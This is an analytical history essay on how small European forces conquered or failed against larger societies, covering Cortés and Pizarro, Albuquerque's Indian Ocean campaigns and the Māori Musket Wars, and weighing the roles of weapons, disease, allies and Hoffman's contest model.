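HistoryNet's account of the fighting at Tlaxcala suggests a smaller advantage. Few Spaniards could afford full plate armour. Tlaxcalan obsidian blades were sharper than steel, though more fragile, and reportedly beheaded two horses with single strokes. A bow or sling could shoot about six times a minute, compared with once a minute for a crossbow and once every 90 seconds for a harquebus, an early musket. Supplies were also short:

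1. Cortés's 32 crossbows, 15 harquebuses and four light cannon together used 400 to 700 pounds of ammunition and powder in an hour of hard fighting.
2. About half of his 200 porters carried food. If the other 100 each carried 50 pounds of ammunition, he had 5,000 pounds.
3. Dividing 5,000 by the hourly use gives between 7 and 12 hours of fighting.

Guns, steel and horses helped a small Spanish force survive long enough to find allies. Without them, the 300 men would probably have died at Tlaxcala. But the guns couldn't have conquered an empire by themselves, because they would have run out of ammunition within a day or so.

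The Aztecs and Incas quickly found ways to reduce the Spanish lead. The Aztecs made extra-long spears to use against riders, steered their canoes in zigzags to avoid gunfire, and lured two Spanish boats into shallow water. They had neither the powder nor the training to use a captured cannon, so they sank it in the lake. The Incas had more time and got further. The archaeologist Alan Covey gives examples of Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder (reviewed in Dyck 2024, *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*).

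The Aztecs could not counter Spanish ships. Cortés had 13 brigantines built for the final siege, most of them 42 feet long and each with a light cannon, and used them to sink canoes on the lake around Tenochtitlan. Ocean-going ships mattered even more. Seven arrived with men and supplies in mid-1520, soon after the Spaniards fled the capital, and three more came early in 1521. The Spaniards could therefore replace a lost army, while the Aztecs could not attack Spain. Similarly, in Kolodny and Feldman's model, a steady supply of migrants let modern humans replace Neanderthals even without any other advantage.

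Townsend concludes that Cortés or some later expedition was bound to defeat the Aztecs. This is plausible as a claim about what Spain could do over decades, but Cortés himself came close to failing several times.

### Smallpox

Hassig estimates that smallpox killed about 40% of the people of central Mexico within a year. The epidemic began after the Spaniards first entered Tenochtitlan, so it does not explain how they got in, but it came just in time to affect the siege.

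Townsend doubts that the epidemic decided the war, because it also struck Cortés's allies. Suppose each side had 100,000 native warriors, and one side also had 1,000 Spaniards who were immune from earlier exposure. If 40% of the warriors on each side died, the balance of numbers would barely change. Each side would have 60,000 warriors left, and the Spaniards would make up 1.6% of their own side instead of 1%.

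The epidemic's political damage fell more heavily on the Aztecs. They had chosen Cuitlahua to succeed Moctezuma, and he needed a successful war to restore their authority over the cities that paid them tribute. He died in the epidemic in December 1520, and his successor, Cuauhtemoc, had only weeks before Cortés returned. Tributary cities that no longer feared the Aztecs as much had less reason to stay loyal.

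In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall gives disease more weight than Townsend does. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, epidemic disease is the first of five factors that he thinks explain the conquest better together. Without smallpox, the siege of 1521 would have been much harder and might have failed. But a long Spanish invasion would probably have led to an epidemic sooner or later, because the ships that brought new soldiers could also bring the disease.

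In Peru, an epidemic had struck before Pizarro reached Cajamarca. Historians disagree about which disease it was, but many think it killed the previous emperor, Huayna Capac, whose sons then fought over the throne. If it did, disease helped Pizarro mainly by dividing the Incas before he arrived.

### Native allies

Cortés divided his forces into three columns for the final siege, each with about 200 Spaniards and 20,000 to 25,000 allied warriors. The Spaniards were about 1% of the troops on land. The archaeologist Carballo (2021) says in *Native conquistadors* that the conquest would have been impossible without such allies, and considers Tlaxcala the most important.

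Tlaxcala had been fighting the Aztecs for nearly sixty years and was losing. According to HistoryNet, a few hundred Spaniards could help it break the Aztec lines. Armies in central Mexico fought in lines with similar weapons, and usually won by breaking through the opposing line and attacking from the side. The larger army nearly always won because it had the longer line. Spanish guns, crossbows and horses could open a gap, and the Tlaxcalans had enough warriors to take advantage of it, which the Spaniards did not. Later in the war, the Tlaxcalans dressed some Spaniards as Indians and hid them in their own ranks so that the Aztecs would attack before noticing them.

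The alliance could easily not have happened. Hassig's *Xicotencatl* describes a rivalry between two of Tlaxcala's four provinces. The army's commander, Xicotencatl the Younger, belonged to one side and wanted to keep fighting the Spaniards. The confederacy's rulers told him four times to stop, but he did so only after some of his troops had withdrawn. If his faction had been stronger, the expedition would probably have been lost and Cortés little remembered.

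Historians disagree about who was using whom in the alliances between Spaniards and native peoples. Hassig concludes in *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest* that the war was mainly a victory of Indians over other Indians, which the Spaniards then exploited. Restall says that native people saw it as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. Townsend replies that Spanish technology kept the allies loyal. Cortés burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages before the confederacy made peace, and other towns joined him after seeing what happened to those that refused.

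One episode during the siege fits both views. On 30 June 1521, the Aztecs captured 68 Spaniards, and many of Cortés's allies went home. According to Cortés, they came back after a ship had brought more powder and crossbows. Townsend infers that they were judging Spanish strength, while Hassig points out that allies in Mexican wars often left and returned as fortunes changed. Both explanations allow for the allies making their own decisions.

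The evidence from Tlaxcala favours Hassig on the main point. The Spaniards couldn't win there with their own weapons and few allies. The Tlaxcalans had fought the Aztecs for decades without Spanish weapons and hadn't won either, so each needed the other to win in 1521. *Myths of military revolution* extends the case for local allies to early European expansion generally. It argues against the military revolution thesis, which attributes that expansion to weapons and armies developed in wars within Europe.

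### Civil war and captured rulers

When Pizarro arrived in Peru, Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a war for the throne. His brother's supporters had reasons to help anyone who opposed him, and so did peoples the Incas had conquered. Thousands of Cañari warriors, for example, joined the Spanish campaign in the north. Covey attributes much more of the conquest to such alliances than Diamond does, and less to technology and disease. The Spaniards probably could not have held Cuzco against a united empire.

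At Cajamarca, surprise mattered more than numbers. Pizarro had 168 men, alone in the mountains, and Atahualpa had an army of some 80,000 nearby. Pizarro asked for a peaceful meeting, and Atahualpa came. Adam Herring, an expert on pre-Columbian Peru at Southern Methodist University, thinks the Incas were overconfident because they didn't understand what horses and metal weapons could do at close quarters. Once Pizarro had captured the emperor, the Inca army held back, probably from fear for his life.

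Cortés gained much less from taking Moctezuma hostage. Hassig accepts the traditional account, in which Cortés seized him within a week of arriving and ruled through him for eight months. Townsend argues that Cortés seized him only in April 1520, when Narváez landed. Cortés had a legal reason to claim earlier control, because the Spanish king could annex only lands that submitted willingly or that he won in a just war. If Moctezuma had already submitted, the Aztecs who fought later were rebels.

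Whichever date is right, the plan failed once the city rebelled. The Aztecs chose a new ruler and drove the Spaniards out. Their empire may also have depended less on one man, because the cities under it kept their own kings and mostly just paid tribute.

When Manco Inca revolted in 1536, the Spaniards held Cuzco without a captive emperor, even though Manco's people had known them for several years and his forces could destroy Spanish columns in the mountains. Capturing Atahualpa was probably essential in 1532, but by the time of the revolt the Spaniards had a base, local allies and a way to bring in more men.

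### Experience of earlier conquests

The Spaniards had conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean before they reached Mexico, and Pizarro knew what Cortés had done there. Kokotajlo suggests that this experience gave them a strategic and diplomatic advantage over people who had never faced such invaders. The Spaniards also had printed reports about distant lands, while Moctezuma's advisers searched their records and found almost nothing about the strangers.

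Experience could also mislead. Cortés had easily beaten a Maya army made up mostly of conscripts, so he attacked the first Tlaxcalans he met, who turned out to be trained soldiers. His later success depended more on the Tlaxcalans' decision to spare him than on what he already knew. Experience probably made both conquests more likely, but several veterans with the same training and equipment failed elsewhere.

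### The expeditions that failed

*Selection on the outcome* is the error of studying only cases where the result of interest occurred. Cortés and Pizarro are famous because they won, so studying only their expeditions makes conquest by a few hundred men seem easier than it was.

After Cortés defeated him, Narváez led another expedition. He landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, but only four members of the expedition reached Mexico, eight years later. Hernando de Soto, who had been at Cajamarca with Pizarro, landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men. He marched through what is now the south-eastern United States for three years and died near the Mississippi. About half of his men reached Mexico, and they left no colony.

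Townsend includes de Soto's fighting in Alabama among her examples of Europeans defeating much larger forces. De Soto won battles but did not gain control of the territory. He found no great capital to seize and no lasting ally, and his men had to keep moving to find food.

Pedro de Alvarado, who had fought beside Cortés and led the invasion of Guatemala, took an expedition to the northern part of the Inca empire in 1534. According to Dyck's review, the expedition lost many people in the snow of the Andes, and the survivors then found that another Spaniard, Diego de Almagro, had already claimed Quito. Much of the suffering fell on enslaved Indigenous people whom Alvarado had forced to come with him.

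The Mapuche of southern Chile held out much longer. They killed the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia in 1553, became expert riders, and destroyed the Spanish towns in their heartland after 1598. Most of that territory stayed independent until the Chilean army occupied it in the nineteenth century. The Mapuche had no emperor for the Spaniards to capture, and once they had horses, the Spaniards lost one of their main advantages.

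The Itza Maya also kept their independence, in the forests of what is now northern Guatemala, until 1697. The Spaniards then attacked their island capital with a boat built on the lakeshore, much as Cortés had done at Tenochtitlan 176 years earlier.

Kokotajlo argues that he did not cherry-pick his cases, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But their size may have made them easier to conquer. A large empire had resentful subjects whom invaders could recruit, stores of food they could use, and a capital whose capture affected the whole empire. People without a central government had nobody with the authority to surrender for all of them, even after losing many battles.

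### What happened to the allies and the population

Tlaxcala's leaders had good reason to expect better treatment from the Spanish than they received. Carballo explains that a dominant city in central Mexico usually taxed its subjects and left their rulers and religion alone. Spain, however, meant to govern its empire directly.

Tlaxcala kept some self-government as an "Indian Republic" for the rest of the sixteenth century, and its soldiers helped Spain fight from Central America to what is now the south-western United States. Its leaders had to keep arguing for its privileges. University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* describes part of a painted manuscript that Tlaxcalan leaders sent to the Spanish crown to ask for exemption from tribute in return for their military help.

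The Kaqchikel Maya of Guatemala fared worse. They joined Alvarado against their neighbours, then turned against him. One of their kings, Cahí Ymox, led a second uprising between 1533 and 1535, but it didn't end Spanish rule.

The Spaniards' allies and enemies both died in enormous numbers. After the first smallpox epidemic, Mexico had more great epidemics in 1545 and 1576, while war, forced labour and hunger killed more people and weakened the survivors. Historians disagree widely about the size of central Mexico's population before 1519, but most estimates imply that it fell by well over half within a century. Restall stresses that many communities nevertheless survived. Millions of people still speak Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, or Quechua, which the Incas spread.

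The conquerors wanted living subjects who would mine silver, grow food and pay tribute. In Peru, the viceroy Francisco de Toledo forced whole communities to move to new settlements and imposed a harsh labour system. The Spaniards depended on Indigenous workers and so had a reason to keep them alive, but they still worked many to death, and they could not stop the epidemics.

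## The Portuguese in the Indian Ocean

Vasco da Gama reached India by sea in 1498, and over the next two decades Portuguese fleets seized ports from the Persian Gulf to the Malay Peninsula. Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed Portugal's possessions in Asia from 1509 to 1515, led the most important attacks. He was a contemporary of Cortés and Pizarro, but his opponents had steel, horses and gunpowder, and smallpox was an old disease in Asia. His campaigns are therefore a rough test of what Europeans could do without the advantages the Spaniards had in the Americas.

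### Victories and defeats, 1508 to 1522

Albuquerque took part in all the attacks on cities listed here. Other commanders fought at Chaul and Diu before he became governor, and in China after his death in 1515.

| Year | Place | Opponent | Result for the Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1508 | Chaul, western India | Fleet from Egypt and Gujarat | Defeat |
| 1509 | Diu, western India | Fleet from Egypt | Victory |
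| 1510 | Calicut, southern India | The city's ruler | Failed attack |
| 1510 | Goa, western India | Sultanate of Bijapur | Captured |
| 1511 | Malacca, Malay Peninsula | The city's sultan | Captured |
| 1513 | Aden, Arabia | The city's defenders | Failed attack |
| 1515 | Hormuz, Persian Gulf | The city's king | Captured |
| 1521 and 1522 | Southern China | Ming fleets | Two defeats |

At Calicut, Albuquerque's men got into the city but had to fight their way back to their ships. He captured Goa for good that November, in his second attack. Both sides used artillery, and the Portuguese found many guns in the captured town (Subrahmanyam and Parker 2008, *Arms and the Asian*). An Italian who took part wrote that the attackers killed about 2,000 of those who resisted, almost all of them Turks or renegade Christians.

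Malacca was a great trading port of more than 100,000 people, but it had no regular fortifications, few gunners and little powder. Albuquerque first bombarded it from his ships, with 400 guns according to one account. When that failed to take the city, 1,500 Portuguese and 800 Chinese and Indian allies stormed the stockade along the shore. They built a timber fort within a month, then a stone one from the city's mosques and houses. The Portuguese held Malacca for 130 years, until the Dutch took it.

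Naval guns failed again in 1512, against a fort near Goa that Bijapur's troops had occupied. Albuquerque had to fight on land, where he used mixed formations of men with pikes and harquebuses. Veterans of the wars in Italy had influenced his choice of these tactics, according to *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (de Jesus, 2021). The formations' advance forced Bijapur's troops to retreat and surrender the fort. At Aden in 1513, the Portuguese commanders lost control of the assault. Hormuz fell in 1515, but its king kept his throne and paid tribute.

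### What ships and guns made possible

The Portuguese were strongest at sea. In 1502, a squadron of 18 ships met about 20 large and 70 small Indian vessels off the Malabar Coast, in south-western India. The Portuguese commander ordered his caravels and larger carracks to sail in a line, fire as they passed through the enemy fleet, then turn and do it again. The gunners had measured powder into bags so that they could reload quickly. The Indian ships also had many guns, but these were small and did no structural damage. Several Indian vessels sank, while the Portuguese escaped almost unharmed.

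Such ships could carry an army to a port, protect its landing and then supply it. They also let the Portuguese threaten merchant shipping over thousands of kilometres, so a few thousand men could tax or disrupt trade they could never have controlled on land.

The advantage was real but not overwhelming. At Chaul in 1508, the Portuguese ran short of gunpowder, and a large enemy gun holed their commander's ship at the waterline. Historians disagree about why the Portuguese won at Diu the following year. De Jesus credits the skilful use of broadsides, while Subrahmanyam and Parker think the desertion of the Egyptians' local allies was decisive.

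Portugal's rivals also copied its weapons quickly. In 1513, Albuquerque told his king that Goa now made better iron guns than Germany, and that his enemies in western India had changed their artillery and fortresses to match Portuguese practice. In 1546, a Portuguese official counted more than 130 cannon bearing Portugal's royal coat of arms in the kingdoms around Cochin, where smugglers had sold them.

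In China, the Portuguese lead in guns shrank within about a year. Ming forces blockaded a Portuguese group near Guangzhou from July to September 1521, and Balfour (1970) describes three ships escaping in a thunderstorm. Another Portuguese fleet arrived in August 1522. The China Project's *Battle of Tunmen* reports that 80 Ming vessels attacked it with cannon fire, whereas the Chinese commander had tried to board the Portuguese ships the year before. Gunn (2024) cites the historian Tonio Andrade's finding that Portuguese guns were markedly superior in the first clash but had at most a much smaller advantage in the second. The Chinese had captured some Portuguese guns and copied them.

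### Why the ports didn't lead to an inland empire

The Portuguese lost most of their advantage away from their ships. In 1547, Governor João de Castro landed near Broach, in Gujarat, with about 1,800 men and faced a sultan with about 5,000 men, plus cavalry, field artillery and war elephants. The Gujaratis began to retreat, and Castro's men chased them until he realised that the sultan was drawing them away from their boats. He went back to the landing place and waited, but the sultan wouldn't fight near the river, so there was no battle.

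This helps explain why coastal forts could survive in places where an inland campaign would have been reckless. Gujarat besieged Diu in 1538 and again in 1546, and the sultan of Ahmadnagar besieged Chaul with a large army in 1570 and 1571. Each time, the Portuguese brought in men or supplies by sea, which they could not have done for an inland fort.

The Portuguese also relied on allies, as the Spaniards had in Mexico. In 1504, the ruler of Calicut attacked the neighbouring port of Cochin, which had sided with Portugal. Chroniclers wrote of 80,000 attackers and 100 Portuguese defenders, but de Jesus estimates no more than about 5,000 attackers against about 130 Portuguese and Cochin's own small army. The defenders used guns to block the narrow passages through the lagoon. An epidemic later added to the attackers' losses, so disease occasionally helped the Portuguese, though far less than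 it had in the Americas.

The Portuguese gained less from alliances inland than Cortés had. They backed Bijapur's enemies, and they could put pressure on its sultan because he needed the horses and sulphur they shipped from the Persian Gulf. But Bijapur and its neighbours already had guns and cavalry, so a few hundred Portuguese were unlikely to decide a war between those states.

Portugal may not have wanted an inland empire. Its rulers were mainly interested in trade, which they could tax from the coast. The case therefore shows only that the Portuguese rarely considered conquering an Indian state, not that conquest was impossible. De Jesus thinks a comparison with Spanish America has little value because conditions were so different. The two cases do differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of disease or guns, but Portugal's experience still counts against any general claim that a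 few hundred Europeans could overthrow an empire.

### The military revolution thesis

Geoffrey Parker is the best-known defender of the military revolution thesis, which traces European conquests overseas to wars within Europe. He and Subrahmanyam identify four developments behind it:

- After about 1430, heavy bronze cannon could destroy tall medieval walls.
- About a century later, engineers designed low, angled fortresses that could withstand cannon.
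- In the early sixteenth century, shipbuilders learned to put heavy guns on large sailing ships.
- After about 1590, European infantry began firing in volleys, with one rank shooting while the others reloaded.

*Empires of the Weak* (Kinkel 2019) summarises a broader version, in which guns and new fortresses forced rulers to raise larger and better-trained armies, which required larger bureaucracies to run them.

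Parker and Subrahmanyam argue that a slight military lead was decisive against technologically isolated societies, as in the Americas. In Asia, they say, Europeans could conquer the most advanced states only after about 1650, when competition among the European powers had produced further innovations. Until then, artillery fortresses helped the Europeans keep what they had already taken.

The dates make it hard to explain Albuquerque's conquests this way. The Portuguese built their first angled bastions in Asia at Diu in 1546 and 1547, more than 30 years after he took Goa, and volley fire came later still. Malacca's old-fashioned walls could resist most local armies. Of the four developments, heavily armed ships mattered most to Albuquerque, but even with them he couldn't take Malacca without landing troops.

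### Sharman's reply

J. C. Sharman, a professor of international relations at Cambridge, rejects the thesis in *Myths of military revolution* and his 2019 book *Empires of the Weak*. He argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over Asian and African states before the Industrial Revolution. Kings fought with huge armies in Europe, but small expeditions and chartered companies carried out the expansion overseas. Sharman thinks they succeeded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to states they couldn't defeat. After their defeats in China, for example, the Portuguese settled at Macau in the 1550s with the permission of Chinese officials.

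He also points to places where Europeans used European methods and still lost. Asian Review of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak* mentions North Africa, where Portugal and the Habsburgs spent enormous sums and committed large armies for little gain, and Mombasa, in East Africa, which had European-style fortifications but fell to the Omanis in 1698.

Sharman accepts that Europeans were stronger at sea but, according to New York Journal of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak*, thinks they won this position by default because the great Asian states cared mainly about land. He is partly right, since few Asian rulers kept a navy and Portugal's opponents at sea were often merchants defending their trade. But the Indian fleet of 1502 had far more ships than the Portuguese and lost because of their heavier guns and better tactics, not out of indifference.

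De Jesus largely agrees with Sharman about land warfare, particularly with his statement that the Portuguese succeeded by "capturing and defending coastal strong points in an environment of political fragmentation". But he thinks Sharman goes too far in saying that Europeans almost never fought overseas as they did at home, since Albuquerque and Castro both used European infantry formations. Yazdani (2021), reviewing *Empires of the Weak*, objects that Sharman underestimates Europe's naval and financial lead, which helped the British defeat the Indian state of Mysore in the 1790s.

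### Hoffman's contest model

In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman asks why Europeans came to dominate gunpowder weapons when the technology began in China. He argues that competition alone can't explain this, because other regions had wars too. He explains the difference with a model of a contest between two rulers.

The rulers can fight for a prize worth *P*. Each must pay a fixed cost *b* to take part, for example to set up an army and a tax system. Each then chooses how much effort to put in, at a cost per unit of *c*₁ for the first ruler and *c*₂ for the second, where *c*₁ is no greater than *c*₂. A ruler's chance of winning is his share of the total effort.

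1. Each ruler adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as it adds to his expected winnings. When both do this, total effort is P/(c₁ + c₂).
2. The second ruler, whose costs are higher, then wins with probability c₁/(c₁ + c₂).
3. After he has paid for his effort and the fixed cost, his expected gain is P(c₁/(c₁ + c₂))² − b.
4. He fights only if this isn't negative, so war occurs when P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)².

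Hoffman adds that rulers learn by doing, so weapons improve faster when total effort is greater. Suppose that the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 10:

| Cost per unit, first ruler | Cost per unit, second ruler | Smallest prize that leads to war | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 50 |
| 1 | 3 | 160 | No war |
| 2 | 2 | 40 | 25 |

The first pair of rulers are evenly matched and can raise money and men easily, which is roughly how Hoffman sees western Europe. In the second pair, one ruler is so much stronger that the other won't challenge him, so there is no war and neither learns anything. This resembles China when a single dynasty dominated the region. The third pair are as willing to fight as the first, but they find it twice as hard to raise money and men, so they put half as much effort into fighting and learn more slowly.

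The model therefore explains how constant warfare could improve weapons quickly in one region and slowly in another. But it assumes that both rulers value the prize equally. Daudin (2016) notes that this conflicts with Hoffman's own account, in which European monarchs cared especially about glory. The model also leaves out the possibility of negotiation, and it can explain better guns only if rulers spend their money on guns. The Mughals, who ruled much of India from the sixteenth century, relied heavily on cavalry, and cannon alone could rarely take India's great hill fortresses.

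### Sharman and Hoffman on the evidence

Sharman is more convincing about Albuquerque's own time. The Portuguese had a clear lead only at sea, and their opponents reduced it within a few years. On land they won some battles and lost others, and their gains depended heavily on allies, supplies brought by sea and divisions among their enemies.

Hoffman mainly claims that Europeans dominated gunpowder weapons by the eighteenth century. A small lead in 1510 doesn't contradict that, because learning takes time. His model also fits Japan's history. Portuguese visitors brought harquebuses there in 1543, during a long period of civil war, and rival warlords copied them. In 1575 Oda Nobunaga used 3,000 gunmen firing in volleys, about 20 years before European armies adopted the method. After the Tokugawa family defeated its last rivals in 1615, it restricted castles and gunmaking, and Japan had almost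 no wars for about two centuries. Learning slowed when nobody was strong enough to challenge the dominant ruler, as in the second line of the table.

India is harder for Hoffman to explain. Its states fought each other often and adopted guns quickly, yet he holds that Europeans were ahead by the eighteenth century. Higher costs for Indian rulers could explain this, as in the third line of the table, and Yazdani's point about European finance makes that plausible. But testing the explanation would require estimates of what Indian and European rulers paid to raise and equip their armies, because without them we could fit almost any outcome by choosing suitable costs.

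## Muskets in New Zealand and the Chatham Islands

The Portuguese differed from their Asian opponents in so many ways that it's hard to tell how much their guns contributed. New Zealand in the early nineteenth century is a better test. Māori tribes shared a language and many customs, and fought hand to hand with the same wooden and stone weapons. Then European ships brought muskets, and some tribes got them years before others.

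The spread of muskets in New Zealand is close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than a researcher give one group something that similar groups lack. But chance didn't decide who got muskets first. *Firearms on the fringe of empire* (Hepburn-Roper, 2022) explains that the Bay of Islands, in the far north, was the most popular port for European ships, which gave the local tribe, Ngāpuhi, a near monopoly on the gun trade. The ships also brought iron tools and customers for Ngāpuhi crops, so muskets weren't the tribe's only advantage.

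### Hongi Hika and the Ngāpuhi raids

Ngāpuhi lost the first battle in which they used muskets. In 1807 or 1808, the neighbouring Ngāti Whātua ambushed them at Moremonui, using only traditional weapons and attacking while Ngāpuhi reloaded. Hongi Hika, later the Ngāpuhi leader, survived by hiding in a swamp, but his uncle and two of his brothers died. According to NZHistory's *Hongi Hika*, he felt obliged to avenge them and became convinced that muskets would work if enough men had them.

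Hongi protected missionaries and visiting ships, which brought him more trade. In 1818 he led an expedition that destroyed 50 villages and took about 2,000 captives. He travelled to England in 1820 and met King George IV. On his way home in 1821, he stopped in Sydney and exchanged most of the gifts he had received in England for 300 muskets. *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners* (Bentley, 1997) reports that observers on a British naval ship had estimated that Ngāpuhi at the Bay of Islands owned 500 muskets in 1820. Hongi's purchase would have increased that stock by more than half.

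Keane, in *Musket wars*, describes the campaigns that followed. These are some of the main ones involving Ngāpuhi:

| Year | Opponents | Result for Ngāpuhi |
|---|---|---|
| 1821 | Ngāti Pāoa, at Auckland | Victory |
| 1822 | Ngāti Maru and the Waikato tribes | Victories |
| 1823 | Te Arawa, at Rotorua | Victory |
| 1825 | Ngāti Whātua | Victory |
| 1828 | Ngāti Pāoa and a Waikato tribe | Defeat |
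| 1831 | Ngāti Hauā and Ngāi Te Rangi | Defeat |
| 1832 | Waikato tribes | Failed invasion |

Hongi crushed Ngāti Pāoa and the Waikato tribes in 1821 and 1822, but about a decade later those tribes were beating Ngāpuhi. The spread of muskets is one explanation. Another is Hongi's death in 1828 from a wound he had received the year before. Keane says that Ngāpuhi could no longer raise such large forces without him.

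In the South Island, as in the North, easy victories ended once the other side had guns. Te Rauparaha, the chief of Ngāti Toa, lost his home on the Waikato coast in 1821 and led his people south to the Kāpiti coast, where they could trade with European ships. From about 1827 he attacked the South Island and conquered much of it, but Ngāi Tahu, the main tribe there, then got muskets too and became much harder to fight. When one of his allies marched the length of the island in 1836, Ngāi Tahu killed him and captured his men.

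### What the muskets and potatoes did

Most of the muskets were poor weapons. Bentley says traders sold cheap, badly made guns partly because Māori would soon need replacements. NZHistory's *The Musket Wars* cites the historian Tom Brooking's view that muskets were slow to reload and unreliable beyond about 50 metres. A skilled user could fire every 15 to 20 seconds, according to Scoop's *Sale of muskets a hit at Kerikeri Mission*. A warrior running at five metres a second would cover 50 metres in ten seconds, so a man with a musket might get only one useful shot before he had to fight with a club.

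A few muskets failed at Moremonui and hundreds succeeded later, partly because a large force could stop a charge with its first volley, or have some men fire while others reloaded. Keane reports that Māori shot badly at first because they had too little powder to practise, but eventually learned to fire in controlled volleys. Muskets also frightened people who had never faced them.

Potatoes may have mattered as much as guns. Custom required men to grow kūmara, the sweet potato, which limited fighting to part of the year. Potatoes, which Europeans had introduced, produced more food per hectare, and women and slaves could grow them. Men were then free to fight for longer, and they could carry potatoes on expeditions of hundreds of kilometres. NZHistory reports that the historians Angela Ballara and James Belich think potatoes contributed more to the bloodshed than muskets did.

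Ballara also argues that the wars would have happened without muskets, because Māori had long fought over land, insults and past killings. Hongi's wish to avenge Moremonui supports this view, as does an 1819 battle between two groups of Ngāpuhi in which both sides used traditional weapons to avoid killing too many of their relatives. The historian Matthew Wright's *Trading Blows* (2026) places the wars within a wider economic revolution brought by British industrial goods, with muskets arriving in large numbers only once the fighting was well under way.

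These arguments are mainly about why Māori fought rather than who won. Potatoes and old grievances help explain why so many tribes went to war and travelled so far, but unequal access to muskets better explains why Ngāpuhi won so often in the early 1820s and less often afterwards.

### Why every tribe had to buy muskets

In 1820 one musket cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs, and its owner still needed powder and lead. Tribes also paid in flax, which people had to scrape and dress by hand. Hongi put captives to work on the flax, so one raid could help pay for the muskets used in the next. Some Māori starved while their pork and potatoes went to European ships.

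A simple example shows why tribes paid anyway. Suppose that buying muskets costs a tribe 3 units of food and labour, and that a tribe with muskets can take 5 units from a neighbour without them. If both tribes are armed, or neither is, they can't take anything from each other. One tribe's gain or loss then depends on both tribes' choices:

| | Neighbour has no muskets | Neighbour has muskets |
|---|---|---|
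| Tribe buys none | 0 | −5 |
| Tribe buys muskets | +2 | −3 |

The tribe is 2 units better off buying muskets whatever its neighbour does. The neighbour faces the same choice, so both buy and each loses 3 units, though they would have lost nothing if neither had bought. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Two tribes might have agreed not to arm, but each would have had trouble checking that the other kept its word, and a third tribe could still have attacked them.

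In this example, buying muskets stops making sense if they cost more than 5 units. In New Zealand, defeat could mean death, slavery or exile, so almost any price was worth paying. But Keane explains that once a tribe had enough guns, it could stop buying them in large numbers and return to its normal work.

Muskets spread fast because Europeans would sell them to almost anyone. A missionary estimated that by 1826 there were many thousands of muskets at the Bay of Islands and the River Thames. Hepburn-Roper's study of shipping records found that Sydney exported more than 18,000 to New Zealand during the 1830s. That is about one for every five or six people, if the Māori population was around 100,000, though some would have replaced broken guns. Māori could close the gap by buying muskets instead of learning to make them, as Ethiopia and Japan later did with modern arms.

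### Deaths, stalemate and Christianity

Nobody knows how many people died in the wars. Keane estimates that around 20,000 died from direct and indirect causes, which would be about a fifth of the population. In the Otago Witness (1931), an official of an Auckland museum claimed 80,000, but that would have left few Māori alive. The wars also drove whole tribes from their land, and Bentley counts forty major migrations.

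Large-scale fighting declined in the 1830s, even as thousands more muskets arrived. Tribes had bought muskets because they feared well-armed rivals, and by then most were heavily armed and had rebuilt their forts to withstand musket fire. An attacker could no longer expect a quick victory, and fear of a rival's muskets became a reason not to attack. Te Papa's *War, migration, and change* describes uneasy truces from around 1830, once almost every tribe had guns.

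The stalemate wasn't the only reason the wars ended. European diseases were spreading, and tribal economies couldn't keep supporting such large campaigns. Christianity also gave people an acceptable reason to leave a killing unavenged in a society where honour required revenge. Newman (2022), in *Peace-making in the Musket Wars*, calls forgiveness a "circuit-breaker". But missionaries had been in New Zealand since 1814, and warring chiefs ignored them for years. NZHistory's *End of the wars* says that missionaries gained influence when rivals were already looking for ways to make peace without losing face. The stalemate probably made peace attractive, and Christianity made it easier to accept.

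### Māori forts and British artillery

The forts that Māori developed for fighting each other later proved effective against the British army. A traditional fort, or *pā*, relied on height and palisades to keep attackers out. Keane describes a newer kind with two fences. The outer fence slowed attackers within easy range of the defenders, who fired through the inner fence from a trench behind it. Some forts had angles that let defenders shoot along the fence at anyone who reached it, and bundles of green flax that deadened enemy shot. Tribes had bought or captured ships' cannon, so fort builders had some experience of artillery before they fought the British.

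At Ōhaeawai, in the north, British troops bombarded one of these forts for about a week in 1845. When they attacked, the defenders killed about 40 of them within minutes. Days later, the Māori abandoned the fort at night. At Gate Pā in 1864, a small garrison sheltered in trenches and covered dugouts through a much heavier bombardment, then drove back the assault. Belich argues that such earthworks offset much of the British advantage in artillery and numbers.

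A fort of timber and earth took little enough work to build that its defenders could abandon it, so even a successful attack might gain the British very little. But Britain could replace its losses, and in the 1860s it had more than 10,000 soldiers in New Zealand, while Māori fighters had to go home to plant and harvest. Tribes had caught up with their rivals by buying muskets, but trade couldn't give them the population and tax revenue that kept a professional army in the field. The colonial government eventually confiscated large areas of Māori land.

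### The invasion of the Chatham Islands

Muskets never spread among the Moriori as they had among Māori tribes. The Moriori are the original people of the Chatham Islands, about 800 km east of mainland New Zealand. Like the Māori, they descended from Polynesians, but they had developed their own language and customs. In 1835 they still kept the law of Nunuku, a chief who had forbidden war and killing centuries earlier.

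That November and December, a European ship carried about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, to the Chatham Islands in two voyages. Both tribes came from Taranaki, on the North Island, which Waikato tribes had repeatedly invaded. According to the historical account in the Māori Affairs Committee's *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill*, the two tribes had heard that the islands were attractive and believed that the Moriori would offer little resistance. They arrived weak from the crowded voyage, and the Moriori fed them and nursed them back to health.

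When the newcomers began claiming the land, about 1,000 Moriori men met in council at Te Awapātiki. Te Ara's *The British* describes their debate. The younger men wanted to fight, and pointed out that they outnumbered the invaders two to one. The elders replied that Nunuku's law was a sacred covenant with their gods. The council kept the law, and the invaders killed about 300 people and enslaved the rest. Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* reports that the Moriori were later proud of not having killed a single Māori.

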